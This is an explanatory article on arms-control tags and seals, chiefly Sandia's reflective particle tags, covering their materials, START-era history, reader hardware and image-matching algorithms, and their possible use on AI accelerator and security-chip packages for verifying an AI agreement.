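# Arms-control tags and seals applied to semiconductor packages

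## What tags and seals prove, and what a chip package is

Tags and seals are devices for checking objects that remain in someone else's possession. A tag is a pattern or device that identifies one particular item, together with whatever attaches it to that item. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a closure or disturbed a surface, but it does not keep anyone out. Governments paid for many of the designs to monitor missiles and nuclear material. Researchers who study how states could verify an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) have since proposed similar devices for computer chips.

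An inspector records an item at a site and leaves. The item stays for months or years in a building controlled by its owner, the host. When the inspector returns, she has to decide whether the object in front of her is the one she recorded, and whether anyone has been inside it. Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, routinely face this problem. With one recent IAEA seal, which is no larger than a coin, an inspector closes a container, hatch or cask, then examines the seal on a later visit. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the agency uses tens of thousands of passive loop seals a year. A loop seal is a wire or optical fibre that passes through a closure and has both ends locked in a seal body, and a passive one contains no electronics.

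### Why count with tags

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated whole classes of missile, so a single sighting of a banned missile would have established a violation. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), then still under negotiation, would let each side keep an agreed number, so inspectors would have to tell a permitted missile from an illegal one of the same type (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, *Tagging RDT&E*, 1994, a report for the US Defense Nuclear Agency). Mobile missiles added a difficulty because they might not stay in place long enough for anyone to count them from a distance (*Sandia Technology*, 1989, the journal of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory).

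Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, observed that if every permitted weapon carries a tag, a numerical limit becomes a ban on untagged weapons. Inspectors no longer need to see every weapon at once, because a single untagged one found anywhere is evidence of a violation.

The tag must be unique and hard to copy. A unique identifier is any mark or feature that distinguishes one item from all others, and it can be as plain as a painted serial number. In the chapter *Tags*, Fetter and Garwin (1990) calculated how much harder it is to detect cheating when the host can copy the tag. They imagined 20,000 permitted tanks at 50 sites, and a host that adds 10 per cent more and paints duplicate numbers on the extra tanks. Inspectors visit two randomly chosen sites a week and look at a tenth of the tanks there. They detect the cheating only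 if they see both tanks that carry the same number, and the chance of that is about 1.4 per cent in each round, or 50 per cent over a year. If the host cannot copy the tag, inspectors need to find only one extra tank. The chance of detection is then 98 per cent after one inspection at one site, because roughly one tank in eleven is illegal and the chance of drawing forty in a row without finding one is about 2 per cent.

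### Three separate claims

An inspector who finds a matching tag wants to conclude that this is the counted item, that nobody has replaced it, and that nobody has opened it. These are separate conclusions, because a host can make any one of them false while leaving another true.

Much of a tag's value depends on the part it is attached to. Suppose a tank has a tag on its fender that nobody can copy or peel off. The host can still unbolt the fender and move it to one tank after another. Each tank would then pass inspection on its way to a hidden depot, because the tag is genuine and matches the inspector's records. Fetter and Garwin proposed tagging the turret instead, because it makes up a large part of the tank's value and is hard to remove or conceal, so a limit on turrets comes close to a limit on tanks.

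Missiles in canisters are a harder case. If the tag is on the missile itself, inspectors have to read it through the canister wall or open the canister. Tagging the canister is easier, but unless inspectors also seal it, the host can take out the permitted missile and put in an undeclared one. The tag then identifies only the canister, not its contents. *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem in a scheme where the host must produce one separate token for each warhead during a short-notice inspection. The count can be correct even if the host has swapped real warheads for mock-ups.

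In *Technologies and Procedures to Verify Warhead Status and Dismantlement*, Garwin (2001) explains that a tag shows an item's claimed identity, while a seal gives assurance that the item is present and that nobody has removed it. But a seal protects only the opening it closes, so an intact seal on the door of a box doesn't show that nobody has cut through the back. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms defines a sealing system as the containment around the material, the means of applying the seal, and the seal itself, and requires the inspector to examine all three.

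Opening an item can matter even if the host doesn't replace it. A host that opens a missile canister and closes it again with the same missile inside may have gained nothing. But a host that opens a measuring instrument can alter it and put the original case back, so the IAEA seals some of its own equipment. With chips, both replacement and opening are concerns.

### From workshop to verdict

The inspecting side normally makes the tags, one for each permitted item. The host has reason to be wary, since a tag might hide a transmitter that a missile could home in on. Fetter and Garwin suggested supplying twice as many tags as the host needs and letting it choose half at random to take apart.

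Someone then has to keep the unattached tags. A host with a stock of them could leave its missiles untagged and attach a tag to whichever one an inspector was about to see. Fetter and Garwin wanted tags that work only if attached within a short period, or that at least show how long they have been in place.

Either side can attach a tag. If the design makes later removal evident enough, the host's own staff could do it, which would save a round of visits. A mark that relies on a natural feature of the item, such as the fibres in a fibreglass canister, needs an inspector on site to record it. In practice, so does the reflective particle tag, a clear resin patch holding randomly placed reflective crystals. *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication* (Merkle, Horak and colleagues, 2010) describes a version in which a field inspector places the tag on the item, the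 resin hardens within minutes, and a camera records the pattern under light from different directions. This record is the reference for every later judgement, so anyone able to alter the file could make a substitute tag pass.

After the inspector leaves, the host holds the tag for most of its working life. *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* (Tolk, 1992) describes tags that must resist copying and transfer after years under the control of a determined adversary, who for some systems might be willing to spend several million dollars to duplicate a single tag. Tolk thinks a fairly simple tag is enough where reliable guards watch the item all the time. The tag must also survive years of heat, vibration, damp and clumsy handling.

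When the inspector returns, she takes the verification reading. *Status of Non-Contact Handheld Imager for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, 2014) outlines the routine, in which the inspector attaches the reader, compares the identification number and the pattern of reflections with those on file, and accepts or rejects the tag. Tolk says she should also check that the reflections come from particles of the right size, shape and apparent material, that the tag looks as if it was made by the proper process, and that it shows no sign of tampering or transfer. She can do most of this with a small hand-held microscope.

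### Two kinds of wrong verdict

No two readings of the same tag are identical. The reader may sit a fraction of a millimetre off its earlier position, or the resin may have a new scratch. Inspectors therefore need a rule for how much difference to tolerate. Any rule can fail a genuine tag (false rejection) or pass a tag that is not the original (false acceptance).

Hill and colleagues give error rates for the reflective particle tag. Their software scored the similarity of two readings from 0 to 100, and the inspector accepted the tag if the score reached a set threshold. With the threshold at 20.6, they put the chance of false rejection at one in a million and the chance of false acceptance at about 3 in 10²². Raising the threshold to 41.2 cut false acceptance to about 5 in 10⁴⁹ but increased false rejection to one in a thousand. If inspectors read 100,000 genuine tags a year, they should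 expect one false alarm every ten years at the lower threshold and a hundred every year at the higher one. The higher threshold would add little practical protection, because false acceptance was already extremely unlikely at the lower one. The lower threshold met the requirement that both rates stay below one in a million.

Hill and colleagues calculated the very small numbers for comparisons between unlike tags, so the numbers measure the chance that one tag happens to resemble another. They are little help in estimating whether a forger who has had a particular tag in the laboratory for three years could copy it.

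False rejections also do damage. Fetter and Garwin warned that frequent false alarms wear down trust between the parties and make cheating easier. A host might even cause them deliberately by damaging its own tags for a while before it moves anything illegal. Merkle and colleagues therefore wanted software that could distinguish a scratch or dent on an intact tag from a cut or a missing piece. The IAEA glossary treats a seal check as a yes-or-no test and notes that, to simplify calculations, planners often assume such a test never errs. That makes it easier to work out how many items to inspect, but inspectors and seals may not be that reliable, and a host would have every reason to look for the exceptions.

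### The anatomy of a chip package

Most people use the word "chip" for a package that contains the actual chip, or die, which is the piece of silicon that holds the circuit. The die is thin and brittle, and its connections are too fine for an ordinary circuit board, so the manufacturer mounts it on a substrate, a small wiring board that spreads those connections out to larger contacts on the underside or along the edges. A moulded body or a lid covers the die. The substrate, the contacts, and the body or lid make up the package. Solder joins the contacts to the circuit board, and on chips that run hot, a heat sink or a liquid-cooled plate presses against the top. The board and the heat sink are not part of the package, and a technician can separate the package from both.

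A security chip is a simple example. It stores cryptographic keys and uses them to sign messages, so that a distant computer can check which machine sent them. A typical one is about five millimetres across. The maker commonly fixes the die to a metal frame instead of a substrate, connects it with hair-thin wires, and moulds black epoxy around the whole assembly. The package has no opening, so reaching the die from above requires grinding the epoxy away or dissolving it with acid. The chip gives off little heat, so its top, which carries the maker's markings, usually stays visible.

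An AI accelerator, the processor that does most of the arithmetic in training and running large AI models, is built differently. Its package can be several centimetres across and often holds one or more large processor dies with stacks of memory beside them. On some accelerators, the manufacturer glues the rim of a separate metal lid over the dies to protect them and spread their heat. Others leave the backs of the dies bare inside a stiffening frame. Hobbyists remove the lids from desktop processors to improve cooling, then put them back. In a running server, a heat sink or cold plate covers the accelerator's lid, so an inspector cannot see the lid or any mark on it.

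Rival states could have reasons to identify both accelerators and security chips. If they agreed to limit computing power for AI, they would probably have to count accelerators, and an agreement that left each side a quota would resemble START far more than the INF Treaty. Whether an accelerator in a data centre was legal would depend on which one it was, and inspectors could not tell that from its appearance. A security chip would matter because inspectors might rely on reports it had signed, even though it adds almost nothing to a country's computing power. A host that replaced it with a chip of its own, or extracted the key from the original, could perhaps sign any report it wanted.

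The limits of the older examples also apply to this hardware. A tag on an accelerator's lid identifies the lid, much as a tag on a canister identifies the canister. A tag on a moulded security chip sits on material that surrounds the die, which seems closer to the case of the tank's turret, though a host with enough time might still get in from below. Direct tests are scarce. Merkle and colleagues ran pull tests of the cured resin on several surfaces, including integrated-circuit chips. Those tests bear on whether a tag would stay on a package, but not on what it would prove about the silicon underneath. It remains to be settled which of three claims a mark on the outside of a package can support: that this is the counted chip, that nobody has replaced it, or that nobody has opened it.

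## Reflective particle tags: materials, randomness and treaty history

The crystals in a reflective particle tag are crushed iron ore, mixed into resin to make a paste. The person applying the tag daubs the paste onto an item and hardens it with a lamp. She cannot control where the crystals settle or which way they face, so she could not make the same tag twice. This is much of the reason the tag is hard to copy. It is hard to move because the resin both glues it to the item and forms part of the pattern.

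### From ore to finished tag

The resin holds only on a clean surface. Merkle and colleagues rubbed their test surfaces lightly with an abrasive and wiped them with propyl alcohol. The tag that Hill and colleagues tested for the Defense Nuclear Agency covered a marked strip about 67 millimetres long and 19 wide.

The crystals are micaceous hematite, also called specular hematite, a form of iron oxide that breaks into shiny, flat-faced grains. Tolk explains that Sandia chose it mainly for the grains' irregular shape, which gives an inspector more to check and a forger more to reproduce. Aluminium-coated flakes of Mylar, a plastic film, would be adequate for most uses where the adversary is less determined. To replace the original supply, Merkle and colleagues got more ore from the same deposit and had it ground to match the old grains in size and reflectivity. The new grains had a mean diameter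 of 177 micrometres, about that of fine sand, and a standard deviation of 88, which means many are half or one and a half times the average size.

The mixture is 28 parts clear resin to 72 parts hematite by weight. Hematite is dense, at 4.93 grams per cubic centimetre, so if the resin has a density of about 1.15, which is typical of acrylics, the crystals fill only a little over a third of the layer's volume. The resin is an equal blend of two commercial products, Gafgard 233 and Ebecryl 3700-20T, that harden under ultraviolet light. Tolk calls the adhesive one of the hardest ingredients to choose. It must be thick enough when wet to keep the crystals from sinking, and it must hold them still once cured, since a crystal that turns even slightly may no longer glint where it did before.

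The ultraviolet lamp never hardens the resin completely, because crystals near the top shade the resin beneath them and cured resin blocks the light. Merkle and colleagues therefore expected the layer's strength to vary from place to place. They also tried a two-part epoxy that needs no lamp, comes already mixed with hematite in a single-use pack, and sets in about five minutes. However, the epoxy would have to repeat the years of testing and security evaluation that the older resin had gone through.

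A tag also needs marks that let an inspector return the reader to its original position. According to Tolk, the reflections change significantly if the reader is off by more than about one millimetre. The tag that Hill and colleagues tested had several such marks, each about 1.5 millimetres wide, with identification numbers and white squares that the software used to line up the two images. For security, Merkle and colleagues planned to place the mark inside the field of crystals on working tags, presumably so that nobody could move it without disturbing the pattern.

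The last step is an optional clear overcoat, which keeps out moisture and absorbs some scratches. Tolk adds that a well-applied overcoat can make the tag harder to copy or transfer. The overcoat does not protect the surface around the tag. BDM, the contractor that employed Hill and his colleagues, exposed tags to salt fog and fungus. Tags on fibreglass and other composites had no serious problems, but on bare aluminium and steel, corrosion around the tags lowered the similarity score by more than 15 points out of 100.

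### Why the pattern changes with the light

Each flat face of a crystal acts as a tiny mirror. It appears bright in the camera image only if a line perpendicular to the face points midway between the lamp and the lens. When the reader switches to another lamp while the camera stays still, the first set of bright faces goes dark and bright points appear elsewhere. If the new lamp is 20 degrees away from the old one, the newly bright faces are tilted about 10 degrees from the first set, ignoring refraction at the resin surface.

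A photograph of the tag would show its printed dots in the same places whichever lamp was on, so changing the lamp immediately exposes a flat copy.

Merkle and colleagues found that images of one tag under two different lamps differ as much as images of two different tags under the same lamp. Each extra lamp therefore gives the inspector almost a new pattern to check, which a forger would have to reproduce with the same set of crystals. The reader that BDM tested had 20 lamps. Merkle and colleagues used two in their prototype for simplicity, but intended to use more in the field to make duplication harder.

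### Bauder's principles of duplication

Don Bauder, who began the work on these tags at Sandia, reduced the problem of copying to four principles, which Tolk reports:

- Anyone with the same technology can duplicate a pattern that its maker produced to a specified design. Tolk's example is the counterfeit holograms then appearing on credit cards from Hong Kong.
- Any feature of a surface can be duplicated. There is a limit to how fine a detail a forger can copy, but it lies beyond any magnification that is practical for field inspectors.
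- Any two-dimensional pattern can be duplicated, however complicated it is.
- The hardest pattern to copy is a multidimensional one that a random process produced.

A reflective particle tag is hard to copy because its pattern is both random and three-dimensional. Randomness alone defeats a forger who repeats the process, but not one who measures the result. Nobody could reproduce a spatter of ink by flicking ink at another card, for example, but anyone could photograph the spatter and print it. Depth makes the tag's appearance change with the angle of view, so an ordinary print will not pass for it. A hologram's appearance also changes with angle, but holograms are made from a master, and a forger who makes an equivalent master can produce as many copies as he likes. The particle tag's random pattern has no master.

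A forger might still be able to copy the tag. Bauder's last principle ranks random patterns with depth above the alternatives but sets no lower limit on the effort a forger would need. The host can examine the tag under a microscope for as long as it likes, and in principle it could record the position and tilt of every reflecting face. To build a copy, Tolk says, it would then have to place thousands of reflectors very accurately. Tolk wrote in 1992 that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed tag, but the difficulty depends on the tools available, which have improved since then.

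The camera looks from one direction, so it mostly records where each bright face is and, from the lamps that light it up, how the face is tilted. It records little about how far down a crystal lies, which makes "depth" a slightly misleading word for what protects the tag. A forger may not need to reproduce the crystals if some other structure gives the right image under each lamp. That should be much easier with two lamps than with 20, and the inspector's microscope check is a defence against it. The principles support choosing a random pattern with depth over a serial number, a hologram or an engraved surface, but how much better it is depends on the reader and the inspection as well as on the tag.

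### Why the glue is part of the pattern

Tolk thinks the identifier most secure against transfer to another missile is a feature of the item itself. If a container's maker could form a random pattern within its walls, moving the pattern to another container would be virtually impossible. But this approach is often impractical when the item already exists or the other side manufactures it.

The particle tag is hard to remove intact because it has no separate label. An ordinary sticker has its identifying pattern on a backing with a layer of glue underneath, so the pattern comes away whole if a solvent or thin blade gets through the glue. In the particle tag, the crystals sit in the glue itself, and anything that softens, stretches or breaks the glue moves them.

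This works only if the tag breaks before it comes off. Tolk requires the adhesive to grip the surface well enough that it breaks into small pieces when someone tries to peel it. If the layer were strong and its grip weak, the tag would lift off in one piece with every crystal still in place. BDM pulled tags at right angles to test surfaces, and they tended to break apart well before they separated from the surface. Removing them also took enough force that accidents and normal wear were very unlikely to detach one.

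The high proportion of ore may help. Merkle and colleagues compared resin containing different amounts of hematite, and the historical 28:72 mixture had the lowest pull strength. Some weakness inside the layer is useful here, provided that the bond to the surface is stronger, although it would be a fault in most glues.

In tests of the epoxy version, most samples broke within the epoxy, as a tag should, but on painted steel at −50°C the paint came off the steel. A host that could loosen the paint under a tag might therefore be able to remove the tag intact and transfer it. Any coated surface could have the same weakness, including the top of a chip package if it has a coating or printed markings.

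### The START tagging programme

By March 1989, Sandia National Laboratories was proposing that American inspectors attach a reflective particle tag to each mobile missile the Soviets declared. Sandia was also working on an electronic tag that inspectors might read through a canister wall, but had not yet found a way to keep the tag's secret identification code from being intercepted.

The US government demonstrated a laboratory prototype of the particle tag to the Soviet delegation in 1989, during the START talks. The Defense Nuclear Agency, which had been in charge of the Pentagon's verification technology since 1988, hired BDM on 15 September 1989 to help turn this and other designs into equipment inspectors could use. The contract was initially worth $3.9 million, and its ceiling later rose to almost $11 million. About $1.7 million went to the particle tag. BDM also had to study Soviet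 ideas for tags, since an agreement that let Americans put devices on Soviet missiles would presumably have let Soviet inspectors do the same to American ones.

BDM and Sandia produced ten prototype systems, which operational personnel tested in Albuquerque in the first week of November 1990. The operators made tags on samples of missile materials, then read them on mock-ups in sunlight, indoor light, darkness and cold. They needed no unusual skill or long training. Bright sunlight spoiled some of the images, and at about −29°C the batteries ran flat before the reader had warmed up. Improved power supplies were still heavy and drained quickly, so the developers decided to drop them and have American negotiators ask for a rule requiring the inspected side to provide electricity.

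On 18 April 1991 the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition ordered an end to development of the system. Another round of tests was due to start four days later. BDM and Sandia finished the modifications they had begun on two of the ten systems and left the other eight unchanged. The Defense Nuclear Agency archived all ten with their software and documents. Hill and colleagues described them as fully functional and estimated that it would take about six more months of work to make the system ready for procurement.

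Sandia meanwhile kept improving the tag. The original version used only Gafgard, under an overcoat of a different resin. The revised version, RPT-2, used the equal blend of Gafgard and Ebecryl that Merkle and colleagues later gave as the historical recipe. RPT-2 was simpler to apply, cured faster, gave brighter reflections and was harder to tamper with. After a second field trial in April 1992, BDM judged it better than the original, but the treaty for which Sandia had designed the tag had already been signed.

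### What the treaties adopted

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START in Moscow on 31 July 1991, and it entered into force on 5 December 1994, according to the US State Department's Office of the Historian. The treaty did require unique identifiers, but these were simple production numbers. Under the official text, the State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, the inspected side applies each number "using its own technology", and the number must contain letters and numerals in a combination that never repeats. The requirement covered only intercontinental missiles for mobile launchers.

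The rules left part of the canister problem unsolved. A canistered missile that existed when the treaty was signed needed a number only on its canister. A new one needed a number on the canister and another on its first stage, and the host had to declare which numbers belonged together. But inspectors might still have only the canister's number to go by, because they could read the first-stage number only if it was visible without opening the canister or if the host took the missile out while eliminating it.

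American negotiators had given up high-technology tags supplied by the inspecting side in the last stage of the talks. The Pentagon ordered work to stop fifteen weeks before the signing, which is consistent with that policy shift but doesn't prove a causal link. Technical failure is an unlikely explanation, because although the prototypes had faults, BDM had already corrected many of them in two systems and thought it could correct the rest in months.

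Intrusiveness probably counted for more. In 1990 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, favoured a rival device called STAR, a loop of glass fibres, because it might not require sticking anything onto the missile. Their interest faded when they learned how risky its schedule was, and the Department of Energy withdrew it in June 1991 for more development. Their preference suggests that even the side that had invented the resin tag disliked having it stuck to its strategic missiles, an objection that did not apply to a number painted on by the owner.

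It also gave up most of what Bauder's principles recommend. A production number is a two-dimensional pattern made to a known design, and the party that applies it is the one with a motive to duplicate it. START made up for some of this with other measures. At factories with permanent monitors, the host had to tell the monitors the number of each new mobile missile before the missile left, and also had to send the number to the other government. A host that wanted to use a duplicate number would therefore have needed an uncounted missile. Inspectors relied on the shared records of these numbers and on access to the sites more than on the mark itself.

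Tags met similar resistance in the negotiations on conventional weapons. Fetter and Garwin had argued for tagging under an agreement on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which might have covered more than 140,000 tanks, aircraft and other items in 21 countries. Checking that many items with human inspectors alone would have been slow and expensive, but tagging them would also have been a huge job, with work on the territory of many governments.

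In August 1991 BDM advised the Defense Nuclear Agency that tagging equipment, or even tracking it by manufacturers' serial numbers, was unlikely to be negotiable in the follow-on CFE talks, and that tagging a large share of the equipment in active units would be impractical. BDM still recommended serial numbers for following equipment through destruction or conversion, and tags for combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Those uses involve fewer items, usually at known places, and units would not have to let inspectors examine equipment in daily service. The obstacle to wider use was access, and perhaps what a full list of equipment would reveal. It can't have been the particle tag's materials or reader, because serial numbers need no new device and still looked too difficult.

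New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, kept the use of identifying numbers applied by the host and extended it to more weapons. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities* required the host to put an identifier on every intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber, using its own technology, and never change it. The host could choose the identifier's size. If a missile was in a canister, the number on its first stage also had to appear on the canister. Inspectors could read the number from a spot chosen by their escort. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that mobile missiles could still be tracked by these numbers, even though the treaty dropped one type of inspection for them.

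Even a painted number required negotiation under New START, which called for a copy of each deployed submarine missile's number "directly on" its launcher, where inspectors could see it. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *New START BCC Plenary Statements* (2013) include a joint statement on the practical problems of putting the number there, more than three years after the treaty was signed.

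The United States and Russia extended New START for five years in February 2021, the longest extension the treaty allowed. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*). It expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a bilateral limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*).

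Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main provisions temporarily, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). With no treaty in force, neither country has to let the other's inspectors read the numbers painted on its missiles.

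## Reading a particle tag and deciding whether it matches

To check a particle tag, an inspector needs a camera, lamps and the pictures from the reference reading, whereas she can check a painted missile number by eye. She has to make the same crystals glint again, and then she or a computer has to decide whether the new pictures are close enough to the old ones.

### From instant prints to video

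The simplest reader was an instant-print camera. Tolk reports that the operator had to realign it for each lighting angle, which made it slow, and that the prints looked like photographs of a starry sky. The inspector compared the "constellations" with those in prints from an earlier visit. Experienced operators matched prints very reliably this way, but they could not always detect slight shifts in a constellation, and a careful counterfeit might differ from the original only in such shifts.

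A 35-millimetre film camera gave much sharper pictures and could stay in one position while the operator switched from lamp to lamp. But she had to develop the film before she knew whether the pictures were any good, and by then the host could have moved a suspicious missile. A still-video camera saved its pictures on a floppy disk, but checking them took extra equipment and comparing them with older ones was very difficult. For its treaty reader, Sandia connected a video camera to a portable computer. The operator could see the tag on a monitor while she positioned the camera, and the computer could compare the images on the spot.

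Hill and colleagues describe a reading with this equipment. The operator puts the reader head over the tag and moves it until the crosshairs on the monitor line up with one of the tag's alignment marks. She starts the sequence, and the reader switches on its 20 lamps one at a time and records an image under each. The tag has three alignment marks, and a treaty could require readings at one, two or all of them. If part of the tag looks odd, she can record it through a video microscope.

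Each image had 484 × 512 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness. Twenty images took up nearly five megabytes, but the reader's floppy disks held only 1.44 megabytes. After the first field test, the developers had the computer store only the brightest 1 per cent of pixels. This cut storage by more than 90 per cent and removed the dull background, so the comparison depended only on light from the crystals. Tolk's *Random Patterns and Biometrics for Counterfeit Deterrence* puts the stored record for a treaty tag at over 250 kilobytes.

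### Why the reader has to return to the same spot

Tolk's rule is that the reader must return to within about a millimetre of its original position, because moving it changes which crystals glint. If the lamp and the lens are both about six centimetres from the tag, a sideways shift of one millimetre changes the direction from the tag to each of them by up to about one degree. Some crystals that were tilted to reflect light into the lens now send it past, and others come into view. A computer can slide the image to line up the crystals that still shine, as it would with an off-centre photograph, but it can't restore the missing ones. Tilting the reader causes the same problem.

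Later contact readers used a rigid frame to avoid the problem. Merkle and colleagues tried two ways of positioning their 2010 prototype. In one, the operator matched lines on a laptop screen to a mark on the tag. In the other, the tag sat in a frame with a notch and unevenly placed pin holes, so the reader fitted only one way round.

*Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, 2014) describes the framed reader that Sandia was using by then. It has four lamps with narrow beams and a small lens opening, so a crystal shows up only if its face is within about one degree of the ideal angle. Much of the system's security comes from this precision, since a forger would have to tilt each copied crystal almost as accurately. The frame helps keep out stray light, but it needs a flat surface, and the host must allow the reader to touch the item.

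### Scoring two images

Before scoring a pair of images, Sandia's treaty reader had to line them up. Its software used white squares on the alignment mark to shift and rotate the verification image until it lined up with the reference image to within about one pixel. It ignored anything outside the area both images covered. Then it tried moving the verification image one pixel in each of eight directions and turning it slightly both ways, and kept the best score.

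Hill and colleagues define the score by treating each image as a vector, a list of brightness values that gives a direction in a space with as many dimensions as there are pixels. If aᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the reference image and bᵢ its brightness in the verification image, the normalised correlation r is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

r = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

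The value of r is close to 1 if the same pixels are bright in both images, and 0 if every pixel that is bright in one image is black in the other. The reader multiplied r by 100 to get the score. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors cancels out overall brightness, so a slightly dim lamp does not lower the score.

Tolk describes another method, which Sandia found slightly easier to program. The computer subtracts one image from the other, pixel by pixel, and compares the "optical energy" left over with the energy in the two originals. If energy means the sum of the squared pixel values, the leftover share E is:

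E = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / (Σ aᵢ² + Σ bᵢ²)

E is 0 for identical images and 1 for images with no bright pixels in common. When both images have the same total energy, E equals 1 − r, so the two methods agree. They differ if the lamps have changed. Doubling the brightness of every pixel in one of two identical images leaves r at 1 but raises E to 0.2, so the computer would have to match the two images' brightness before calculating E.

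An invented strip of six pixels is enough to try both formulas:

| Reading | Pixel values | Score (100 × r) | Leftover energy (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reading | 9, 0, 0, 6, 0, 2 | – | – |
| Verification reading, same tag | 8, 0, 1, 5, 0, 2 | 99 | 0.01 |
| The same verification reading, one pixel too far right | 0, 8, 0, 1, 5, 0 | 6 | 0.94 |
| A different tag | 0, 7, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 7 | 0.94 |

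For the same tag, Σ aᵢbᵢ is 9×8 + 6×5 + 2×2 = 106. The sums of squares are 121 and 94, so r = 106 / √(121 × 94) = 0.99. If that reading is shifted by one pixel, the genuine tag scores no better than a different tag, so the software tries several positions.

The 20 lamps give 20 scores, and the threshold of 20.6 applies to their median. Using the median protects a genuine tag from a few spoiled images. However, a copy could fail completely under nine lamps and still pass if it scored well under the other eleven and the inspector looked only at the median.

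### The Universal Reader

In the field test of November 1990, BDM predicted that the reader would wrongly accept about two tags in 100 million. But it rejected genuine tags too often, especially in extreme cold. Scores were also higher when the same set of equipment took both readings than when two different sets did. That would be awkward for a treaty, since an inspectorate with many readers could not always send the same one back to the same missile.

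BDM then developed the Universal videographic Reader from an earlier Sandia design, to read both particle tags and loop seals that contain reflective particles. It still took 20 images, but BDM angled the lamps towards the centre of the tag to light the whole pattern more evenly. Technicians adjusted each reader's focus, magnification, alignment and camera gain against standard targets before sending it out, and the operator carried a small target to check it in the field. Scores still varied between sets of equipment, but BDM judged the differences too small to matter in practice.

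The operator wore the battery and electronics in a backpack and talked to her colleague over a headset. The computer could stay in a vehicle, connected by a 150-foot (46-metre) fibre-optic cable. Eight BDM employees who had not worked on the reader tried it in April 1992, because outside agencies could not supply testers. Some switched it off by accident when they turned or bent over, so BDM replaced the power button with a toggle switch.

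BDM kept the target of one in a million for both kinds of error. To be 95 per cent confident of a rate that low, inspectors would need about three million independent readings without an error, which is more than a trial of ordinary size can provide. For the 1990 test, BDM fitted probability curves to a much smaller number of scores and used the curves to predict how often an extreme score would occur. The prediction depends on how accurate the curves are at their far ends, where there are few or no readings to check them against.

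### Matching features instead of pixels

*Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication* (Gonzales, Wang and colleagues, 2009) describes a different way to compare images. The software finds thousands of small details in each image and checks whether they have the same arrangement in both. The researchers expected this method to cope better with weathering and minor damage, because a tag can lose some details without changing the arrangement of the rest.

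The software first looks for patches with clear edges. It raises a brightness threshold from 0 to 255 and, at each level, joins neighbouring pixels at or below the threshold into groups. If a group stays about the same size while the threshold rises through many levels, the software keeps it as a feature. It then works from 255 down to 0 to find bright patches as well as dark ones. These patches are called maximally stable extremal regions, and one tag image contained 12,215 of them.

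Next, it turns each feature into a descriptor, a list of numbers that it can compare with others. It resizes the patch to 16 × 16 pixels, finds the direction in which brightness changes at each pixel, and rotates the patch so that its dominant direction always points the same way. It then divides the patch into 16 blocks and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each block, which gives 128 numbers. This method is called the scale-invariant feature transform, or SIFT. Two features match if their descriptors are close enough and the best candidate is at least 20 per cent better than the runner-up.

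Some of these matches are accidental, and the software removes them with a method called random sample consensus (RANSAC). It picks three matched pairs at random and calculates the affine transformation that maps the three points in one image onto their partners in the other. An affine transformation can shift, turn, stretch and skew an image. It has six unknowns, and each pair of points gives two equations, so three pairs are enough to determine it. The software then applies the transformation to all the other matched features and counts how many land within one pixel of their partners. It repeats this with new random choices and keeps the transformation with the highest count.

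The transformation must be small as well as have a large amount of support. The inspector has lined up the camera with the tag, so the two images should differ only slightly in position. Gonzales and colleagues therefore accepted a transformation only if it shifted the image by less than 100 pixels in each direction, changed its scale by less than 2 per cent and rotated it by less than 2 degrees.

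### The tests of 2009 and 2010

Gonzales and colleagues had 4,932 images of 244 tags, taken with light from four directions. They chose one image of each tag and compared it with every image in the collection, for a total of 1,203,408 comparisons. Only images of the same tag under the same light should match. The score was the percentage of features in the new image that supported the best transformation.

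| | Comparisons | Mean score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should match | 1,005 | 45.47% | 3.28% | 55.42% |
| Should not match | 1,192,297 | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.46% |

The average non-matching pair scored about as low as the method allows. RANSAC always finds at least three supporting features, because any three feature pairs fit the transformation computed from them, so the lowest possible score is three features out of 12,000, or 0.025 per cent.

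The gap between the worst true match and the best false one was much narrower. A pass mark between 0.46 and 3.28 per cent would have sorted every pair correctly, but the worst true match scored less than a tenth of the average. Gonzales and colleagues traced the low scores to poor focus. An inspector with a slightly blurrier image might have rejected a genuine tag, so the reader's ability to detect a bad image matters as much as the pass mark.

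With the limits on shift, scale and rotation, the decision depended much less on that gap. Even when the researchers ignored the score, all 1,005 true matches met the limits and no false match did. They still advised against relying on the limits alone, because two different tags could occasionally produce an acceptable transformation by chance.

The two rows of the table add up to 1,193,302, which is 10,106 fewer than the number of comparisons attempted. Gonzales and colleagues do not explain the difference. The total equals 242 × 4,931, the number left if they had excluded two of the 244 chosen images and had not compared any image with itself. If they did exclude two images, their reason matters, because poor images produced the lowest genuine scores and excluding two more of them could have made the gap look wider than it was.

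The number of comparisons also makes the test look larger than it was, because the researchers used the same 244 tags repeatedly. They had only 1,005 comparisons for false rejection. Even if these were independent, finding no errors in them would only rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a false-rejection rate above about 0.3 per cent.

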